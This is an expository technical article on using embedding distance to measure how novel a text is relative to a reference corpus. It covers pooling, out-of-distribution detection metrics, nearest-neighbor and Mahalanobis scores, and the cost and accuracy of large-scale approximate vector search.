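# Embedding distance as a measure of how novel a text is

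## What embedding distance measures

Embedding distance measures how different a text is from an existing collection of texts. A neural network, called the embedding model or encoder, turns each text into an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers, of fixed length. The network is trained to place texts with similar content close together, so a new text counts as novel if its embedding is far from all the others. Engineers use these distances to flag inputs that may be unfamiliar to a language model and to remove texts with repeated content from training data.

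The older method counts shared words, so it fails on paraphrases. *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances* (Kusner et al., 2015) compares "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois" with "The President greets the press in Chicago". These sentences share only function words such as "the" and "in", so by word counts the Chicago sentence is no closer to the Obama sentence than to "The band gave a concert in Japan". Kusner and colleagues gave each word a vector learned from the words that usually appear near it, and computed how far the words of one sentence must move to reach those of the other. The Chicago sentence was 1.07 from the Obama sentence and 1.63 from the band sentence. Current encoders instead compress the whole text into one vector.

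### From a sentence to a vector

A tokenizer splits "The weather is lovely today." into tokens, here five words and a full stop. The encoder gives each token a starting vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes a token's vector using the vectors of other tokens in the text, so the vector for "lovely" comes to depend on "weather". These intermediate vectors are called hidden states.

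The text now has one hidden state per token, and a comparison between texts needs one vector per text. Pooling is the step that reduces the many to one. The commonest kind, mean pooling, takes the average. For a text of $n$ tokens with final hidden states $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j, \qquad u = \frac{\mu}{\lVert \mu \rVert}.$$

The division by the length of $\mu$ gives $u$ a length of exactly 1, so that only its direction matters.

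Averaging token vectors can lose information. If one text has the token vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) and another has (2, 2) twice, both average to (2, 2), so the two texts get the same embedding. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) scores pairs of texts from 0 to 1, with high scores for pairs that have similar averages but differently spread tokens. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the score averaged 0.396 for BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, and 0.018 for GTE-base, an encoder made by training BERT further on text pairs. Further training usually lowers the score, but all-MiniLM-L12-v2, a popular small encoder, scored higher than the model it was trained from.

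Some encoders use a single token's hidden state instead of the average. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) appends an end marker to the text and uses the marker's hidden state from the last layer. In its models, each token's vector depends only on the tokens before it, so only the end marker's vector draws on the whole text. The embeddings have 1,024 numbers in the smallest of the three models and 4,096 in the largest.

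To compare two embeddings, most people use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For vectors of length 1 it equals the dot product, and it fixes the ordinary straight-line distance too:

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v).$$

*Semantic Textual Similarity*, from the documentation of the Sentence Transformers software library, reports cosine similarities for the weather sentence under a small encoder. The similarity is 0.67 with "It's so sunny outside!", which has no words in common with it, and 0.10 with "He drove to the stadium." These correspond to distances of about 0.82 and 1.34 between unit vectors.

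An encoder places a paraphrase near the original because it was trained to do so. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) compared cosine similarities with human ratings of how related two sentences are, with and without such training. The scores are rank correlations, times 100, averaged over seven benchmarks. Without the training, the hidden state of BERT's opening marker scored 29 and the mean of all BERT's hidden states scored 55. Averaging GloVe vectors, an older kind with one fixed vector per word, did better, at 61. After training on about a million sentence pairs labeled as entailing, contradicting or neutral, the same network scored 75.

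What counts as "close" therefore depends on the pairs in the training set. Zhang and colleagues train their encoder to give a query a higher cosine similarity with a matching document than with non-matching ones. In Sentence Transformers' *Quickstart*, the smallest of these encoders puts the question "Which planet is known as the Red Planet?" at 0.61 from a sentence about the iron minerals in Mars's soil, and at 0.44 from one that calls Jupiter the largest planet. The Mars sentence shares no words with the question and isn't a paraphrase of it. The encoder places them together because one is relevant to the other, a looser relation than having the same meaning.

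### The reference set

A novelty score also depends on the reference set, the texts from which one measures. Researchers use two very different kinds.

The reference texts for measuring distance can be the data of a single task or a pretraining corpus, the large body of text a language model first learned from. The 20 Newsgroups collection, for example, is task data with 11,293 training texts sorted into 20 topics, and anyone can embed and inspect all of it in minutes. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, searched two public pretraining corpora in full, C4 and the Pile, for the nearest document to each test example. Such a search takes a lot of computation, and outsiders can't do it for most leading commercial models because the developers keep the corpus secret.

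Most research on out-of-distribution (OOD) text, meaning text drawn from a different source than the reference set, uses task data as the reference. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) says in a footnote that "in-distribution" refers to the downstream dataset, not the pretraining data. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem by a labeled training set with a fixed list of classes. It also argues that large language models still need OOD detection because the texts they learned from stop at a cut-off date, but this argument concerns the pretraining corpus rather than the labeled training set in its definition.

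A text can easily be far from a reference set without being new to the model. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) gives "Who was the first American in space?" as an example of text far outside a set of film-review sentences. It tests LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, which had learned from a large part of the public web, so questions like that one were surely not new to them. Flagging the question correctly identifies it as something other than a film review, but doesn't show whether LLaMA can answer it.

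### Kinds of shift

Text from the same source as the reference set is in-distribution. Researchers sort out-of-distribution (OOD) text into several kinds, using two overlapping schemes.

One way to classify out-of-distribution (OOD) text is by how far its source is from the reference set. Liu and colleagues use "far-OOD" for text from a different domain, such as a question about space among film reviews. Near-OOD text comes from the same domain but belongs to classes that the reference set lacks. For example, if the reference set contains only bank transfer requests, "What is in my bank accounts?" is near-OOD.

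The other way is based on which features of the text have changed. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) divide these into semantic features, which are tied to the label a classifier must predict, and background features, which are independent of it. In a semantic shift, the semantic features change, as when a flight-booking system gets a request for a meal voucher. In a background shift, which other researchers call a covariate or non-semantic shift, the background features change. In their example, a sentiment classifier moves from film reviews to book reviews, where "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise but "book" replaces "movie".

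"Semantic" is a misleading word here because a shift is semantic only relative to a set of labels, and a general-purpose encoder computes its vectors without using those labels. Most people would say that a book review and a film review differ in meaning, and an encoder may well place them apart, but for a sentiment task that difference is all background.

Researchers usually label a distribution shift without first measuring its size. As Yauney and colleagues point out, researchers tend to assume that datasets are dissimilar because of how they were assembled. "Far-OOD" normally means that the texts came from a different dataset, whether or not their embeddings are far apart.

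### AUROC and FPR95 on ten texts

Two figures appear in almost every experiment on OOD text. An invented example with ten reviews shows how they work. The reference set consists of film reviews. Five of the ten reviews are new film reviews, and the other five are restaurant reviews. A language model has judged whether each review is favorable.

| Text | Distance | Source | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
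| A | 0.21 | film | right |
| B | 0.28 | film | right |
| C | 0.30 | restaurant | wrong |
| D | 0.35 | film | wrong |
| E | 0.44 | film | right |
| F | 0.58 | restaurant | right |
| G | 0.62 | film | wrong |
| H | 0.71 | restaurant | wrong |
| I | 0.83 | restaurant | right |
| J | 0.90 | restaurant | right |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*), so it can be computed by counting pairs. If the restaurant reviews are the positives and the film reviews are the negatives, there are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. Text C has a larger distance than two of the film reviews (A and B), F has a larger distance than four, and H, I and J each have a larger distance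 than all five. The restaurant review therefore scores higher in 2 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 21 pairs, and the AUROC is 21/25 = 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

FPR95 is closer to what an operator faces, who has to choose one threshold. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) defines it as the chance that an OOD example passes as in-distribution when the threshold accepts 95% of the in-distribution examples. Lower values are better. With only five film reviews, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold must be 0.62, the distance of text G. Two of the five restaurant reviews, C and F, fall below it, so the FPR95 is 40%.

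One odd film review, G, accounts for much of the high FPR95. If its distance had been 0.45, the FPR95 would have been 20% instead of 40%, while the AUROC would have risen only from 0.84 to 0.88. FPR95 depends heavily on the few in-distribution texts that lie farthest out, so a filter can have a respectable AUROC and still perform poorly. In one of Liu and colleagues' near-OOD tests on banking requests, with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the AUROC was 0.90, but 57% of the OOD requests got through.

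Papers define the false alarm rate slightly differently. Arora and colleagues swap the roles of the two groups, setting the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD texts and reporting the share of in-distribution texts that are wrongly flagged. For the ten reviews, this rate is 60%, because a threshold that catches text C also flags D, E and G.

### Another source, or a worse answer

So far the positives have been texts from another source. The same distances can also be used to try to predict whether the model will do worse on a text. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting OOD examples and detecting misclassified ones as separate problems in 2016. In the table, the model got C, D, G and H wrong. If those four are the positives and the other six are the negatives, 12 of the 24 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.5. The distance separates film reviews from restaurant reviews quite well,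 but it predicts errors no better than chance here, because the model errs on two of the five reviews from each source.

Real text can also be easy to tell apart from a classifier's training data without being harder to classify. Arora and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter classifier on the sentiment of short film reviews, then tested it on Yelp reviews of businesses. The Yelp reviews were easy to tell apart from the film reviews (AUROC 0.987), but the classifier got 94.4% of them right, compared with 93.8% of the film reviews. The detector used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, instead of embedding distance. Whichever detector is used, being easy to detect is different from being hard to classify. Another of their classifiers, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, lost 22.6 points of accuracy on a new dataset that was,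 if anything, slightly harder to tell apart from its training data (AUROC 0.946) than the Yelp reviews were.

A text from another source can also lie close by in embedding space. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance, which is also one of the two main scores for text, separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, because training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats. This figure does not apply to text, because an encoder trained on varied text should preserve more distinctions than a three-class image classifier. The mechanism might still apply, since two texts can be far apart only along differences that the encoder represents.

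Yauney and colleagues tested a hard task on familiar-looking text, using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. It is easy to tell whether a post came from the bicycle forum or the one on theoretical computer science. When the researchers instead asked whether the author had posted before or after noon, accuracy fell to chance, even though the posts were about as similar to the pretraining corpus as before. A distance computed from the posts alone could not have predicted this drop, because the difficulty lies in what the model has to predict about them.

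## Nearest-neighbor distance and how it is computed over large corpora

The most direct novelty score is the distance from a new text to the closest text in the reference set. Researchers usually generalize this a little and take the distance to the k-th closest text, for some whole number k that they choose. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, worked out the score for image classifiers and tested what it depends on. The procedure is the same for text, and Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons (2023), in *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models*, apply it to embeddings from BERT. It has four steps:

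1. Run every reference text through the encoder and store the embeddings. This happens only once.
2. Divide each embedding by its length, so that all of them have length 1.
3. Embed and normalize the new text, compute its straight-line distance to every stored embedding, and sort the distances from smallest to largest. The k-th distance in the list, $r_k$, is the score.
4. Flag the text as OOD if $r_k$ is above a threshold.

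Sun and colleagues choose the threshold from in-distribution data alone, so they don't have to guess what unfamiliar text will look like. They typically set it so that 95% of this data passes, as for FPR95, which means the filter rejects about 5% of familiar texts. The data must come from outside the reference set, because a text that is already in the set is its own nearest neighbor at distance 0. The threshold does not indicate how many OOD texts will pass.

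Once embeddings are normalized to unit length, the squared distance between two of them is $2\,(1 - \cos(u, v))$, so the neighbor with the highest cosine is also the closest. When Sun and colleagues skipped normalization, the FPR95 on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labeled photographs, got worse by 61 percentage points. Their network gave familiar images longer vectors than unfamiliar ones, and two long vectors can be far apart even if they point in similar directions.

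### Choosing k

Suppose the five reference texts closest to a new text have cosine similarities to it of 0.92, 0.81, 0.78, 0.40 and 0.35. The formula converts these to distances. The last column shows a common variant of the score, which averages the first k distances instead of using only the k-th.

| k | Cosine | Distance to the k-th neighbor | Average of the first k distances |
|---|---|---|---|
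| 1 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 1.14 | 0.78 |

With a threshold of 0.9, this text is familiar at k = 3 and novel at k = 5. The average changes less abruptly and stays below 0.9 throughout. The choice of k also determines whether one close match is enough to make a text familiar. Suppose a second text also has its closest match at cosine 0.92, but no other neighbor above 0.38. Both texts score 0.40 at k = 1, but at k = 3 the second text's distance is at least 1.11, so it counts as novel.

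The right number of neighbors, k, depends on what the score is for. Using k = 1 suits a check for whether an exam question leaked into a training corpus, since one copy is enough. A larger k is better for judging whether a corpus covers a topic well. But a large k also makes texts on small topics look novel, as would happen to every text about beekeeping if k were 50 and the reference set had only 20 texts on the subject. Duplicates have the opposite effect. If a corpus contains 100 copies of the same license notice, the notice's 50 nearest neighbors are all the same text, so k = 50 gives no more protection against an isolated match than k = 1.

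Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k, from 1 to 5,000. They chose 50 for one set of 50,000 images, 200 for another set of the same size with more classes, and 1,000 for ImageNet. These values are between 0.1% and 0.4% of the reference set, but this range may not suit text. On ImageNet, averaging the k distances worked about as well as using the k-th, but they preferred the k-th because it has a clearer theoretical meaning.

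Distance to a single neighbor can also mislead when that neighbor is an outlier. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that some ImageNet training images have extreme embeddings, which tend to lie closer to near-OOD images than to new in-distribution ones. They clipped any coordinate of a stored embedding that was too far from that coordinate's average, which lowered the FPR95 of nearest-neighbor distance by 5.65 points on a near-OOD dataset.

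The plain score did well on images when the network was well trained. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 38.5% over four OOD datasets, against 63.2% for a Mahalanobis score computed from the same network's embeddings. Much of this performance was due to the embeddings. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, the FPR95 fell from 30.8% with an ordinary classifier to 10.9% after contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together.

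### Distance as an estimate of density

There is a reason to prefer the k-th distance beyond its good results: it estimates how densely the reference set fills the space around a text. If k of the N reference texts lie within distance $r_k$ of a point $z$, the ball of that radius holds a share k/N of the reference set. Density is share per unit of volume, and the volume of a ball in d dimensions is a constant $c$ times $r^d$, so

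$$\hat{p}(z) = \frac{k}{N\,c\,r_k(z)^{d}}.$$

With k and N fixed, only the distance $r_k$ varies from text to text, so ranking texts from smallest to largest distance ranks them from highest to lowest estimated density. In 20 dimensions, a 10% larger distance means an estimated density about 6.7 times lower, because $1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$.

Sun and colleagues use this to prove that thresholding $r_k$ matches the best possible classifier built on the estimated densities. For the proof, they assume that OOD data is equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense regions. A text then counts as novel if it lies where reference texts are sparse, so a text on a rare subject that the corpus contains can score the same as one on a subject that is missing from it.

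The proof also needs the density estimate to be accurate, but its guarantee of accuracy is weak for embeddings with many coordinates. The estimation error has a term $(k/N)^{1/(m-1)}$, where m is the number of coordinates in the embedding. With the 2,048 coordinates of the ImageNet experiments and k/N of about one in a thousand, this term is 0.997. A much larger reference set would hardly reduce it. If distance tracks density in practice, it must be because real embeddings vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates.

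The number of directions in which data varies around a point is its intrinsic dimension, and one can estimate it from how quickly the number of neighbors grows with the radius. Maghrebi, Eslami and Dayan (2026), in *A Power Law in Logarithm's Clothing*, measured it on samples of a million vectors. They got about 30 for Wikipedia texts embedded with 768 coordinates and about 46 for arXiv papers embedded with 1,536. At an intrinsic dimension of 30, a ball with a 10% larger radius holds about 17 times as many texts. Where the reference texts are evenly spread, the 50th neighbor is therefore only about 14% farther away than the first. The choice of k matters most where they are unevenly spread, as in the example with a gap between the third and fourth neighbors.

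The intrinsic dimension also varies within a dataset. Maghrebi and colleagues compared the 20% of queries with the highest intrinsic dimension to the 20% with the lowest on two image sets and one set of word vectors, and found gaps of at least 8 to 11. Because the exponent d differs between regions, the same distance can correspond to quite different densities, so the two rankings match only approximately.

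The local outlier factor, a method from 2000, is meant to correct for uneven density by dividing the average density around a text's neighbors by the density around the text itself. For example, a slightly odd weather report might be 0.4 from its nearest neighbors in a region where weather reports are typically 0.1 apart, while a poem might be 0.7 from its nearest neighbors in a region where poems are typically 0.7 apart. The poem is more novel by plain distance, but the weather report is more novel by the local outlier factor because it is unusually far from its neighbors for its region.

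The local outlier factor did much worse than plain nearest-neighbor distance in the one direct comparison Sun and colleagues ran. With the same CIFAR-10 embeddings, it had an FPR95 of 40.1% and an AUROC of 0.935, against 10.9% and 0.979 for nearest-neighbor distance. One possible reason is that a relative measure can rate a text as normal even when it is far from everything, if its few neighbors are just as isolated. The experiment used only images and a single value of k, so it doesn't establish which measure works better for text.

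### How corpus size and sampling change the distance

Solving the density formula for the distance gives

$$r_k = \left(\frac{k}{N\,c\,\hat{p}}\right)^{1/d}.$$

The distance from a text to its nearest neighbor shrinks as the reference set grows, even if the added texts have the same mix of subjects as the existing ones. In *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, Hardt and Sun (2023) embedded the 210 million texts of the Pile and found that the average distance from a held-out text to its nearest neighbor kept falling as they added more of the corpus.

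The exponent 1/d makes the effect modest. Searching a random 1% of a corpus, with the same k, multiplies a typical distance by $100^{1/d}$. This factor is about 1.26 at an intrinsic dimension of 20, 1.17 at 30, and 1.11 at 46. Maghrebi and colleagues also found that, for most of their datasets, the intrinsic dimension rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of vectors, so distances should shrink more and more slowly as a corpus grows.

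Even a modest difference in distance can make a comparison misleading. Cosines of 0.70 and 0.59 correspond to distances of 0.77 and 0.91, which differ by a factor of 1.17. A text may seem closer to one corpus than to another only because the first corpus is larger. The threshold and the scores also have to come from the same reference set. If an engineer sets a threshold using a 1% sample and then searches the full corpus, the distances shrink and the filter lets more unfamiliar text through.

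Shrinking k in proportion to the corpus undoes most of the inflation, since the formula depends only on the ratio k/N. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet images and reduced k from 1,000 to 10, the FPR95 rose from 38.5% to 39.2%. A sample may therefore be enough for flagging texts from another source.

But this doesn't work at k = 1, because k can't be reduced any further. If exactly one text in the corpus closely matches the query, a 1% sample misses it 99% of the time. Even if the corpus has 100 copies of the match, the sample misses all of them 37% of the time. Hardt and Sun found that about 4% of 10,000 held-out texts from the Pile, or about 400, had a near-exact match in the full index. If each had only one such match, a search of a 1% sample would have found matches for about four of them. A sample can therefore show how well a corpus covers a topic, but not that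 a particular text is absent.

### Cutting up and embedding a corpus

Before searching, an engineer has to decide what counts as one text, because encoders accept a limited number of tokens and web pages, papers and books often exceed that limit.

One way to reduce computation is to embed only the beginning of each document. Shi, Min and colleagues (2023) did this in *In-Context Pretraining*, embedding the first 512 tokens of each of 235 million documents from Common Crawl, a large public scrape of the web. They needed every document's nearest neighbors so they could place related documents next to each other in a language model's training data. The documents came to 306 billion tokens, or about 1,300 each on average, so more than half of the text was left out of the index. That is fine for finding related documents, but it is a problem for a novelty score, because a passage copied from the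 middle of a long document would look new.

The alternative is to split documents into chunks and embed each chunk. For a 2025 contest in answering questions from web documents, the organizers split 15 million documents at sentence boundaries into chunks of up to 512 tokens (*SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report*, 2025). *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) indexes an entire 1.5-trillion-token training corpus so that users can trace a model's output to similar training passages. It adds sentences to a chunk until the chunk reaches 150 tokens for web text or 256 for mathematics and code. This produces about 11 billion chunks, with an average length of 136 tokens.

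With chunking, the distance measures how closely a passage of a few sentences resembles some other passage, so a document made entirely of familiar passages in a new order can score as familiar. New texts also need the same chunking as the corpus, or differences in length will add to the distance.

Some researchers use an even finer unit, the token, and store one vector for each, computed from the words before it. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) does this to collect, for every position in a training corpus, the words that followed in similar contexts. A corpus of N tokens needs N searches through N vectors, so the work grows with the square of the corpus size.

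Embedding is often the largest expense. In *As We May Search* (2026), which tests collections of up to a million documents on an Apple M1 processor, the encoder accounts for over 99% of the set-up time. For larger corpora there is a simple estimate. Running a network over a text takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter and token, and training takes about 6. If an encoder with $N_e$ parameters reads the same tokens on which a language model with $N_m$ parameters was trained once, then

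$$\frac{\text{cost of embedding}}{\text{cost of training}} \approx \frac{2 N_e}{6 N_m} = \frac{N_e}{3 N_m}.$$

Embedding with a 0.6-billion-parameter encoder, the size used for the 11 billion chunks, would add 2.5% to the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model. Embedding can take more compute than training when the encoder is large and the language model is small. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) uses an 8-billion-parameter encoder, and embedding its largest collection took more compute than training any of its language models with up to 233 million parameters. For its 3-billion-parameter model, which had a longer training run, embedding took 24% as much compute as training.

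### Searching without looking at everything

An exact search compares the query with every stored vector. For Shi and colleagues' 235 million documents, each represented by a vector with 768 coordinates, that requires about 180 billion multiplications per query, and the vectors alone take up 723 GB. Exact search is still feasible at this scale with enough machines. Hardt and Sun split the Pile's vectors across 180 servers, which searched their parts separately, and answered a query in 1.35 seconds on average. But at that rate, finding the neighbors of all 235 million documents one after another would take ten years.

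Engineers therefore use approximate search, and most of the large indexes combine clustering with compression.

Clustering reduces the number of vectors a program must compare with each query. The program first picks a few thousand centers spread across the data and assigns each vector to the nearest one. At search time, it compares the query with the centers, then with the vectors in only the closest clusters. Shi and colleagues used 32,768 clusters of about 7,200 documents each and searched 64 clusters per query, or about 460,000 documents (0.2% of the corpus). *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* (2026) points out that this method misses any neighbor in a cluster it doesn't search.

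The usual compression method is product quantization. It cuts each vector into short pieces and replaces each piece with the number of the most similar entry in a small codebook, typically of 256 entries, so each piece takes one byte. Shi and colleagues reduced each vector from 3,072 bytes to 256 this way, and the whole index to 62 GB. Finding the ten nearest neighbors of each of the 235 million documents then took 6 hours on 32 GPUs, or about 3 milliseconds of GPU time per document.

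*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* compresses its vectors more heavily, from 4,096 bytes each to 64. Uncompressed, the 11 billion vectors would need 45 TB. The compressed index takes up 808 GB on disk, and the program loads only the clusters it needs into memory. This index is nearly the same size as Hardt and Sun's exact index but holds about 50 times as many vectors.

| Index | Vectors | Bytes per vector | Size | Search |
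|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt and Sun | 210 million | 4,096 | 810 GB | exact |
| Shi and colleagues | 235 million | 256 | 62 GB | 64 of 32,768 clusters |
| *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* | 11 billion | 64 | 808 GB | 16 clusters |

The texts take up memory as well as the vectors. Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025) repeated part of Hardt and Sun's work in *Reproducibility Report* and put the original hardware at 30 machines with about 7.7 TB of memory in total. They reduced the requirement to 960 GB by storing the texts on disk and keeping only their positions in memory, but the average query slowed to about 5 seconds.

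The main alternative to clustering is a graph. The index links each vector to a few dozen others, mostly near ones, and a search follows the links toward the query. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) uses such a graph for its public search service over large web collections. Graph search is fast, but Maghrebi and colleagues found on eight datasets that, over most of the range, the computation needed to keep accuracy constant grows as corpus size raised to a power between 0 and 1, rather than logarithmically, as many articles state. If that power were 0.3, a corpus 100 times larger would need about four times as many comparisons per query. With fixed settings, the search stays fast but misses more neighbors as the corpus grows.

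### What approximate search misses

Engineers measure the quality of an approximate search by its recall, the share of the true k nearest neighbors that it returns. Search engines need high recall because users see the results. A novelty score uses only a distance, so the accuracy of that distance matters more than which neighbors the search returns.

A missed neighbor can only make a text look more novel, because the k-th closest of the texts found can't be closer than the k-th closest of all texts. The effect is usually small. If a search misses half of the true neighbors at random, the k-th text it returns is about the 2k-th closest overall, and at an intrinsic dimension of 30 its distance is only 2.3% larger than the true k-th distance. The error is large if the missed neighbor was the only close one. But clustering, unlike random sampling, rarely misses a near copy, because two almost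 identical vectors nearly always fall into the same cluster.

Compression, by contrast, changes the distances themselves and can make them larger or smaller. The standard remedy is to find candidates with the compressed index, then recompute their distances from the original vectors. This requires keeping the original vectors on disk, which takes at least 22 TB for 11 billion chunks, even at half precision. *Hidden relationships in a document-derived property graph* (2026) describes a similar method for collections of more than about 100,000 vectors, in which a graph index finds the candidates and the exact formula still scores them.

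Published recall figures can overstate how well an index works. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports a recall of 96.8% for the 11 billion chunks. The test searched for 1,000 chunks taken from the index and counted how many appeared among their own ten nearest neighbors. These are the easiest possible queries, since each has an exact match in the index, and the search still missed 3.2% of them. The figure doesn't measure how well the index finds the neighbors of a text it doesn't contain, which is what matters for novelty.

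Engineers often tune an index with queries drawn from the stored data, and its recall can drop sharply on queries unlike that data. *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases* (2026) gives an example of a clustered index whose average recall fell to 0.37. Tuning with 1,000 real queries mostly solved the problem, though a few indexes still didn't reach the target of 0.99. *OOD-DiskANN* (2022) reports that searches for out-of-distribution queries can take about ten times as long, and the benchmark *VIBE* (2025) finds that general-purpose methods do significantly worse on them.

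However, the drop to 0.37 came from searching images with text queries, and an encoder that handles both tends to place images and text in separate regions of the embedding space. The loss can be much smaller when the queries and the indexed items are both text. In *SOLO* (2026), which tests an index of 200,000 text embeddings, out-of-distribution queries raised the share of missed neighbors from 0.41% to 0.74%.

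These errors do little harm to a filter that flags unfamiliar text, since they exaggerate the distance of texts that were already far away. They matter more when the goal is to measure how far a text is from a corpus, or to find out whether it has any close match there. A good check is to run an exact search once for a few hundred of the new texts and compare the results. Exact search won't remove hubness, the tendency of a few texts to turn up as neighbors of very many others, because hubness comes from the embeddings.

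### When the corpus is secret

These methods require access to the training corpus. Outsiders don't have that access for most leading commercial models, so they have to measure the distance from something else.

Researchers who don't have a model's training data can use a public corpus as a stand-in. Zhou and colleagues in effect did this when they used neighbors from the Pile to fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model whose developers hadn't disclosed its training data. Public search services such as the one in *DeepResearchGym* save researchers from building an index, but a ranked list of results can't replace distances computed with an encoder the researchers choose themselves.

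A stand-in corpus gives one-sided evidence. Adding texts to a reference set can lower the distance to the k-th neighbor but never raise it, so if the secret corpus includes all of the stand-in, a text close to the stand-in is at least as close to the secret corpus. A large distance to the stand-in is weak evidence that the text is far from the secret corpus, because the developer may have trained on private or licensed text, or on newer web pages, that would have been much closer. Filtering also weakens the inference from a small distance, because developers discard a lot of web text before training and may have removed the matching document.

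Researchers who need the true distance can instead study a model with a published corpus, such as Olmo 3, and hope that the findings carry over to other models. Developers could also run the search themselves and release only the distances for particular texts. This would keep the corpus private, but outsiders would have to trust the developer's choice of encoder, chunks and index settings.

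## Mahalanobis distance and its variants

Mahalanobis distance compares a new text with a summary of the reference texts, rather than with individual texts as a nearest-neighbor search does. The summary consists of the average embedding and how much the embeddings vary in each direction. The new text's deviation from the average counts for more in directions where the reference texts vary less.

Computing the score takes four steps:

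1. Embed the $n$ reference texts as $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and average them to get the mean $\mu$.
2. Compute the covariance matrix, $\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (z_i - \mu)(z_i - \mu)^\top$. For embeddings with $d$ coordinates it has $d$ rows and $d$ columns. The diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record which coordinates rise and fall together.
3. Invert the matrix to get $\Sigma^{-1}$.
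4. Embed the new text as $z$ and compute

$$D^2(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu).$$

Most papers use $D^2$ rather than $D$ as the score, which leaves the ranking of texts unchanged. The threshold can again come from held-out in-distribution texts.

The formula is easier to read along the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, which are $d$ perpendicular directions $v_1, \dots, v_d$ in which the embeddings vary independently of one another, without correlation. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along $v_j$, then

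$$D^2(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\big(v_j^\top (z-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

Each term is the squared number of standard deviations by which the text differs from the mean in one direction. A text that is 3 standard deviations from the mean in one direction and exactly average in all others scores 9.

Like the distance to the k-th neighbor, this score estimates density, but it assumes the distribution has a particular shape. If the reference embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, with a single peak at $\mu$, the negative log-likelihood of a text is $\frac{1}{2}D^2(z)$ plus a constant, so the texts with the largest distances are the least likely.

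Mahalanobis distance also stays the same under any invertible linear map of the embeddings. If $Az + b$ replaces every $z$, the covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$, and the $A$'s cancel in the formula. Multiplying one coordinate by 10 could change every text's nearest neighbors, but it doesn't change any Mahalanobis distance. Dividing each embedding by its length isn't a linear map, so it changes the score. The drawback of this invariance is that a direction the encoder barely uses gets the same weight as one that carries most of the content.

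### One mean per class

A classifier's training data comes with labels, and examples with different labels tend to form separate groups. Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, gave each class $c$ its own mean and scored an input by its distance to the closest class:

$$D^2(z) = \min_c\, (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c).$$

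All classes share one covariance matrix, computed by subtracting the class mean from each embedding and pooling the results. The idea comes from linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that models each class as a Gaussian with the same covariance. Under this model, the class probabilities have the same form as those from a neural classifier's last layer. Lee and colleagues checked the assumption by assigning each image to the class with the closest mean. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that this worked at least as well as the classifier's own output.

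A shared covariance also makes distances to different classes comparable. As *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) points out, classes with separate covariances require the full likelihood, which includes a term for how widely each class spreads. Suppose embeddings have one coordinate, and class A has a standard deviation of 1 while class B has one of 10. A text 2 units from A's mean and 10 units from B's has squared Mahalanobis distances of 4 and 1. It is more than twice as likely under A, despite the smaller distance to B, because B spreads its probability over a range ten times as wide.

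### How many texts the covariance needs

If there are fewer reference texts than coordinates, the sample doesn't vary at all in some directions, so the covariance matrix has no inverse and the formula would divide by zero. Sharing one covariance matrix across topics also helps with this problem. The 20 Newsgroups collection has about 565 training texts per topic, too few to estimate a separate covariance matrix for each topic with 768-coordinate embeddings, but its 11,293 texts together are enough for a shared one.

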